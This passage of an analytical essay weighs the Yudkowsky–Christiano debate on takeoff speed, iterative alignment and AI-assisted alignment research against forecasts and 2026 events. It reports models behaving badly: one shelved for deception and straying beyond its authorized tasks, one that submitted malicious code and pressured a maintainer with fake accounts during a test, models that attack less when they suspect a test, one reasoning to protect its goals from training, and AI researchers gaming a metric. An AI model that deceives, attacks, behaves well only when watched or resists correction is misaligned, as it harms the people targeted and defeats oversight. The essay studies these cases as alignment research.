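Wentworth's result depends heavily on the 20% of problems that stay hidden forever. The reader replied that there is some chance none of them is fatal, but Wentworth thought that would take a miracle. The model also assumes that researchers' skills stay fixed, although experience with weaker AIs might teach them to ask better questions. Wentworth expects progress of that kind, but from mathematical tools for seeing inside an AI. He thinks experiments on weak AIs add little to what researchers can learn from other goal-directed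 systems.

He argued more broadly in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022) that humanity probably survives if people can see alignment problems and iterate on them, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails. This is sound advice about where extra work is most valuable, but it is not evidence of how common those cases are.

### AI that can do alignment research

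If people can't find the hidden problems, AIs might. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to help that much would already be dangerous. He argued this in November 2021 in discussions with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Ngo had suggested that fairly narrow AIs might do better alignment research than people without being able to destroy the world. In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky compared a safely weak AI that does world-saving work to "nonwet water". He said the danger comes from how powerful the work is, however the AI does it.

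He asked for concrete examples, and Shah gave three:

- An AI could examine a neural network and attach understandable names to its parts.
- It could rewrite the network as readable computer code.
- It could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use for training or testing.

Shah thought an AI could become very good at connecting a network's internals to human concepts without becoming a general planner.

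Yudkowsky agreed that such tools were worth trying, but said they had always been part of the plan and wouldn't be enough. Better tools might show developers that an AI was planning to kill them without showing them how to make it stop. He suspected that people who hoped for help from AI were mixing up an AI that summarized the research literature, which would be safe but make little difference, with one that produced a complete textbook on alignment, which would be powerful and unsafe.

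Much of the disagreement is about what lies between those two. Shah expects AI to improve as its rules of thumb gradually become less shallow, until they amount to the kind of planning Yudkowsky fears. On that view, there should be a period when AIs are useful researchers whose plans are still simple enough for people to check. Yudkowsky expects a sharper change between AIs that rely on many rules of thumb and AIs that really plan. If he is right, that period could be very short or might never come.

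Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether alignment would carry over from weak tasks to powerful ones. Shah proposed training an AI on everyday tasks such as replying to emails, with people judging the replies, and checking whether it learned what they wanted in general. Yudkowsky objected that tasks powerful enough to save the world differ fundamentally from tasks weak enough to be safe. Shah replied that a difference alone proves little, since a self-driving system trained only on blue cars can probably also drive a red one. Yudkowsky accepted that some things would generalize, and expected that planning ability would but corrigibility would not. Shah was not confident either that the scheme was safe or that it was unsafe.

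### Granting years of human-level AI

MIRI restated its case in the 2025 essay *The Problem*, which argues that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The essay also warns that many alignment problems of superintelligence don't appear naturally in AIs too weak to be dangerous.

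Shlegeris objected that the essay left out a stage in which AIs are roughly as good as people at programming and research but much stronger ones don't yet exist. If that stage lasts several years, developers can study misalignment in these AIs, use them for alignment research and have them guard against more dangerous AIs. He thought a three-year stage would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

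His colleague Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated how much such AIs might do even in a shorter period. He assumed they were well aligned, better than top human experts and about 50 times as fast. If they spent 20% of their effort on alignment, two months of their work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 experts. A defender of the essay complained that this assumes the hardest part, since the AIs have to be aligned before anyone can trust their work. Greenblatt put the chance of reaching that point and handing over successfully at perhaps 35%.

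*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, uses human evolution to argue that training an AI toward a goal doesn't make the AI want that goal. It also compares the first critical try to launching a space probe, which engineers can test extensively on Earth but can't bring back for repairs.

Arguing about *The Problem* that year, Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon raised in a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, its keepers must apply what they learned from a harmless young dragon to one that could burn the city down. He supposed that two dozen things change as the dragon grows. The keepers see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine another six, but the last six surprise them. Even if two-thirds of their solutions survive those surprises, the keepers die because the other third fail.

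That conclusion assumes every solution has to work. If the solutions are overlapping safeguards, any one of which can stop the AI, two-thirds of them might be plenty. Shlegeris also saw no reason for so many things to change together when progress is gradual.

His main reply was that Yudkowsky had conflated the point at which AIs start wanting to take over with the point at which they could succeed. If AIs want to take over long before they are able to, developers have a chance to catch them plotting and test remedies. If the ability comes long before the desire, developers have very capable help that isn't working against them. The worst case is that both points arrive at nearly the same time. Faster progress makes that more likely, so a slower takeoff does weaken Yudkowsky's objection. But developers who catch an early AI plotting still have to find a remedy that works on its successors.

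## What forecasts and successive models have shown so far

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried several times to find events that their views would predict differently. They had little success because each thought his view fitted the ordinary world well, but they did name a few markers, most of which concern how smoothly AI improves. The evidence on whether alignment lessons carry over to stronger systems comes mainly from tests on successive models in 2026.

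### The Riemann hypothesis

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed possible bets, Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur, before world output grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky thought this order would fit his view better, since he expected AI to do astonishing things while the economy barely changed. Christiano then played down the significance of such a proof, calling it "not that surprising" because 7% growth would come fairly late in a takeoff, leaving plenty of time for a proof first.

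The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did come first. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had written with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The International Monetary Fund was forecasting world growth of only 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

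Christiano's estimate was for an automated proof, and this one seems close enough to count, although Alpöge did a good deal of the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge says he steered Claude to the right approach and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

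The result slightly favours Yudkowsky. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years, and 65% if it took longer. Christiano's estimate was one in three, so the result was roughly 1.2 to 2 times as likely on Yudkowsky's view. The comparison is rough because the two weren't estimating quite the same event.

The way the proof arrived is more informative about continuity. Anthropic had already reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a new partial result. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that one of them concerned a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on the same day to a more general form of the theorem 41 days later.

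People who follow AI closely expected the proof much later than it came, even though the weaker results were public. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the proof for 2035, about nine years too late, and as recently as July it had predicted the 2040s. Superforecasters, who have strong records on past questions, gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Gradual progress evidently doesn't guarantee useful warning of when AI will cross a particular threshold.

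Yudkowsky called the proof a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind it to work on anything that people can definitely test, including AI research. Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, these methods would speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because they depend on clear tests. An AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether it has succeeded, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a system will stay aligned once it is able to take over.

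### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

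Under the terms in Christiano's post, Yudkowsky gets one bit of credit, a factor of two, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano had also said beforehand that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He did better on a second forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The systems that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 solved five of the six problems but failed to solve the last, which was the hardest.

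Before he lost the bet, Christiano warned that it would be weak evidence about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. That was reasonable in 2022, but it would be a poor excuse for the surprises of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were by then competing openly for famous results.

### Predictions about money

In September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed OpenAI's new programming model Codex, Christiano suggested that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings would bring it to less than $320 million a year by 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its programming tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nearly eight times that amount.

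The comparison is loose because Claude Code is a rival product, but Christiano clearly underestimated how fast the market would grow. Growth from $10 million to $2.5 billion is eight doublings, or one about every seven months since he made the forecast. Yudkowsky had suggested that he himself should win if the income looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, but two totals several years apart can't show whether it did. He had also said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so neither outcome would have counted much against his view.

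Christiano was also wrong about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He expected competition to bring down its high prices, and offered to bet that its shares would do worse than those of TSMC, which manufactures the chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen several times as much as TSMC's. One company's share price is weak evidence about AI, but his case for smooth progress relies on competitors closing large gaps quickly, and Nvidia's competitors did not do so.

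His more important assumption, that powerful AI would come from a busy, well-funded field, has held up. The leading systems of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they were developed from the language models that many people were already working on in 2021. No small team has overtaken these companies with a neglected method.

Yudkowsky said he would start to feel that he was living in Christiano's world if investment in a single model passed $50 billion, and would feel it much more strongly at $10 trillion. Nobody is near $10 trillion. It is hard to tell whether any model has passed $50 billion, because companies seldom disclose what one model costs, and the total depends on whether it includes failed experiments and a share of the data centres.

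### Smooth progress that is not slow

The best general measure of continuity is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch judged that score to be above the earlier trend.

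Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. That is a noticeable step, but much smaller than AlphaGo's jump, which Christiano measured in years. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. This roughly matches Christiano's prediction that in a crowded field, rivals stay close together and large leads are rare.

However, in December 2025 Epoch found that the index had been rising almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before. A developer who planned alignment work around the older rate would have had about half the expected time for each step in capability, even though every model closely resembled the one before it.

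Takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's output test despite this smooth progress, since world output is growing at about 3% a year, with no sign of a four-year doubling. The index also averages many skills, so it could rise steadily while one dangerous ability jumped. It doesn't show whether an AI has crossed the concealment threshold in Yudkowsky's example.

On the whole, the record since 2021 supports Christiano's view of the shape of progress but counts strongly against his view of its speed. He was also wrong about some of what AI would do first. This record doesn't settle whether alignment transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones.

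### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

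OpenAI iterated here by testing a model before release, finding a problem and giving up a planned launch. Christiano's argument depends on developers doing this. The case also shows that alignment doesn't improve automatically from one version to the next. OpenAI had years of experience with earlier models, and its training still produced one it was unwilling to sell.

The later release, of GPT-6.2 Astra, is weaker evidence. It implies that OpenAI was satisfied with the model, but developers can be satisfied either because they fixed the cause of the bad behaviour or because they trained away the signs of it. The AI in Christiano's example, which cares only about its reviews, would also look like a success at this stage. GPT-6.1 Astra's developers were able to see it fail and withdraw it, but they would be able to do neither if a model failed on a first critical try.

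### Claude models that attacked less

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

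*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This is consistent with Soares's earlier argument that an AI's good answers to moral questions reveal little about what it will do.

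Newer Claude models attacked less, which seems to show that a lesson from earlier models carried over. But they also said more often that they were being tested, and suspecting a test could also explain the drop. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model attacks in 40% of runs when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, it attacks in 36% of runs overall. If a newer version suspects a test in 60% of runs, it attacks in only 16%. The attack rate has more than halved, even though the newer version is just as likely to attack when it believes the situation is real.

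Researchers could look only at runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested, but it may suspect a test without saying so. This problem should get worse as models get better at recognizing artificial situations. A successful takeover attempt would by definition happen outside a test, so developers most need to know how models behave outside tests, which is the condition they find hardest to reproduce.

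### Reasoning about its own training

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. In these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

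Here Christiano can fairly claim that a worrying behaviour has appeared early. GLM-5.3 shows it only occasionally, and in written reasoning that people can read. Researchers can now study when it appears and whether a given change in training removes it, while the model is still too weak for a mistake to be irreversible.

However, the finding weakens one of his other arguments. He expects developers to keep an AI aligned by correcting it as it grows more capable, which assumes that training changes the AI's goals as they intend. An AI that chooses its behaviour to influence its training can resist the correction. Such thinking appeared in GLM-5.3's visible reasoning, but a stronger system might have good reason to hide it. Developers may give it that reason if they penalize these thoughts whenever they see them.

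### Weak supervisors and strong students

All these findings are about how current models behave. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried to study the later situation, in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small model in place of the human supervisors and GPT-4 in place of the superhuman system.

In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers was closed. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to stick with its own confident answers where the teacher disagreed. When they trained it to predict which chatbot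 replies people would prefer, it closed only about 10% by default.

The first two results are encouraging because they show that a strong model can learn the intended task from a weak supervisor, not just copy its labels. The third is less encouraging because predicting human preferences is the task closest to how companies align chatbots. GPT-4 also had no motive to mislead its supervisor, and the researchers had the correct answers to compare with its own. Neither condition would necessarily hold for a system past the first critical try.

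A successor from April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, also tested bootstrapping. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve this kind of training in small open models. Human researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The AIs closed 97% after several more days. Their best method also worked on new tasks, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming.

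However, when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The AIs had done better alignment research than people by a clear measure, but in some cases they had also tried to game that measure. Anthropic could discover all this because it could check the answers. The experiment supports Christiano's hope that AI can help with alignment before it is dangerous, but it also shows why good results on small models need testing again at every step.

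### How much time developers have

AI is already doing a substantial share of AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that when OpenAI staff gave AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

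In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that once AI's output in a field was comparable to people's, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. A success rate that doubles in seven months is much closer to his forecast than to a sudden leap. But staff decide which tasks to give the agents, and if they learned to choose more suitable ones, the rate would rise without any change in the agents. The rate also doesn't directly measure success in alignment research, which is harder to recognize.

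In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would add time by requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Sixty to ninety days is long enough for some useful iteration. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within 50 days of the news that it had shelved the model's predecessor, although it may have started on the problem earlier. The wait would help less with problems that take longer to fix. In the earlier example of shrinking doubling times, where each alignment fix takes three months, it would allow one fix at most. In Wentworth's model of hidden problems, researchers who had 60 to 90 days would find 71% to 74% of them. If five of the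 problems were fatal, the researchers would have only about a one in five chance of finding all five.

AI systems doing research could get much more done in the same period, but Greenblatt assumed they were already well aligned when estimating how much more. If developers can't tell whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it suspects it is being tested, they would have to spend much of that period finding out whether they could trust it.
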